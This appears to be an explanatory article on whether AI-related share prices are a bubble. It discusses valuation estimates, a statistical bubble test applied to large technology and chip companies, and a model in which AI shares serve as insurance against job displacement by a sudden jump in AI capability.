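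An important assumption is that AI raises productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, eventually making output and earnings about 15% higher. The present value of that gain depends on the discount rate and on how much of the extra output shareholders receive. A rough calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much these two factors matter. American output is about $30 trillion a year. Suppose it would grow 4% a year without AI, and that AI adds 1.5% to it in the first year, 3% in the second and so on up to 15%.

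| Shareholders' part of the extra output | Discount rate | Present value of their gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | $7.6 trillion |
| 10% | 7% | $13.8 trillion |
| 10% | 6.25% | $19 trillion |
| 25% | 9% | $19 trillion |

After-tax profits are roughly a tenth of American output, so the first row is a natural starting point, and it is close to Goldman's baseline. To reach $19 trillion, shareholders would have to keep a much larger part of the gains than they do of ordinary output, or accept a low return on a risky investment. They could do well if AI replaced a lot of paid work, because income would move from wages to profits.

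Wilson and Chang suggest two reasons investors might pay too much even for a real innovation. First, investors may rely on forecasts that can't all come true, for example that chip designers, AI developers and cloud companies will each keep most of the profit from the same customer's spending. Second, investors may treat a temporary boom in profits as permanent, when competition usually reduces those profits over time.

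The comparison with $19 trillion is also harsher on AI companies than it first seems. ChatGPT was released near the bottom of the 2022 sell-off, so part of the gain since then was an ordinary recovery. Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet sell worldwide, while the $8 trillion covers only the American economy. AI companies can also take profits from other companies, as software investors feared, and so gain more than AI adds to total profits. Goldman's own portfolio strategists thought valuations were high but not at bubble levels.

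Chip shares then doubled in the first half of 2026. Goldman had published its estimate a few weeks before the end of 2025, and even after the fall on 4 December 2026 the index was 32% higher than at the end of that year. The autumn fall therefore reversed only part of the rise, and Wilson and Chang already thought the earlier prices were ahead of AI's likely effect on the economy. Higher expected profits could justify some of the remaining increase.

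### Statistical tests for a bubble

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, looked for bubbles using share prices alone, without estimating what any company is worth. They fitted a simple equation to each company's daily share price:

xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + recent price changes + uₜ

Here xₜ is the price on day t, μ is a constant and uₜ is that day's random shock. If δ is one, the price is a random walk, in which a high price does not make a further rise more likely. If δ is above one, each rise tends to lead to a larger one. With δ at 1.002, the price grows by about 0.2% a day, or 65% a year. Sarkar and Wells call such growth explosive and treat it as the mark of a bubble.

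Each time Sarkar and Wells added a day of prices, they estimated δ again, subtracted one from it, and multiplied the result by the number of days. If this statistic stayed above a threshold for two months, they dated the start of the bubble to the day it first crossed. The threshold is close to the level that 10% of simulated random walks exceed. An older version of the test assumes that prices are about equally volatile throughout, so it can mistake a turbulent period for a bubble. Sarkar and Wells modified the test to allow for changing volatility.

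For 2022 to 2026, the older test found bubbles in eleven of twelve large technology and chip companies, while the new one found them in six.

| Company | Result of the new test, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | Bubble from October 2025, still going |
| TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and others | Bubble from September 2025, still going |
| Micron, which makes memory chips | Bubble from October 2025, still going |
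| Nvidia | Bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 |
| Broadcom and Palantir | Shorter or weaker bubbles |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla and ASML | No bubble |

Sarkar and Wells found no bubble in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2026, although the same method finds one from April 1995 to September 2000. The evidence for individual companies is weaker than it looks in the table. When they calculated a 95% range for each company's δ, only Micron's lay entirely above one.

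The test's main weakness is that it ignores profits. With 1,000 days of data, the threshold is about 0.69, so a price that rose smoothly by about 19% a year would exceed it. A company could be in a "bubble" by this definition even if its earnings grew that fast and its price-earnings multiple never changed. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the financial year that covers most of its supposed bubble.

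Nvidia's share price since then also counts against the test. Adjusted for a later share split, its highest closing price during that period was about $136. At the end of November 2026, after one of the worst falls in chip shares since 2008, the price was $152.55, so everyone who bought at those closing prices had made money. The result for Alphabet has held up better so far, since its shares ended 29 October 2026 about 9% below their price at the end of 2025.

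### AI shares as insurance

High prices for AI shares might also be reasonable if people buy them partly for protection. Someone who expects AI to threaten their job could buy Nvidia shares in the hope that they would soar at the same time. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies displacement-risk theory to this idea. Chen, who works at America's Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write the main text and derive the results from an outline.

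Each year in the model, there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can do. When one happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but a typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Most of the gains go to people who own private stakes in AI companies. The household can buy only listed shares. AI companies initially pay 15% of all dividends, and a singularity raises this to 32%, so their dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level (1.5 × 0.32/0.15). Other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times their old level.

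The household would value those extra dividends highly because it would be poorer. In the model, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ measures how much the household dislikes risk. Chen sets γ at 4. After a 25% fall in consumption, an extra dollar would be worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much as before.

The table gives the resulting price-dividend ratios, meaning the share price divided by the yearly dividend.

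| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0%, and one singularity in five kills everyone | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% yearly chance is enough to double the price of AI shares relative to their dividends. The risk of extinction reduces this effect because an insurance payout is useless if nobody survives to collect it.

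Most of the doubling depends on the household becoming poorer. If a singularity left the household's consumption unchanged, AI shares in the model would be only about 20% more expensive than others at the 1% probability, purely because their expected dividends are higher. If the household shared fully in the 50% gain, they would be 4% more expensive. Someone who thinks AI will make ordinary people richer therefore has little reason to pay extra for this insurance.

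Chen acknowledges that a proposition in the paper about whether households would block AI development is incorrect as written, but the price-dividend ratios don't depend on it. The evidence is a bigger problem. Chen notes that the Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which is consistent with the model, but faster earnings growth explains part of that gap. No singularity has happened, so nobody knows whether AI shares would pay off when households needed the money. On 5 November AI shares fell much further than the rest of the market, which makes them poor protection against ordinary losses.

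The model could still explain why chip shares fall when voters turn against data centres. If the votes slow AI down, displacement becomes less likely and insurance against it is worth less. In the model, cutting the yearly chance of a singularity from 1% to 0.5% lowers AI share prices by 42% and other share prices by 17%. The insurance should also lose value once ordinary investors can buy shares in the AI developers themselves. By 20 November 2026 they could buy Anthropic's, after a record listing mentioned alongside the German market report *Nasdaq 100* (2026). But worries about delays, debt and OpenAI's sales would have lowered chip prices in the same weeks even if nobody had bought the shares as insurance.
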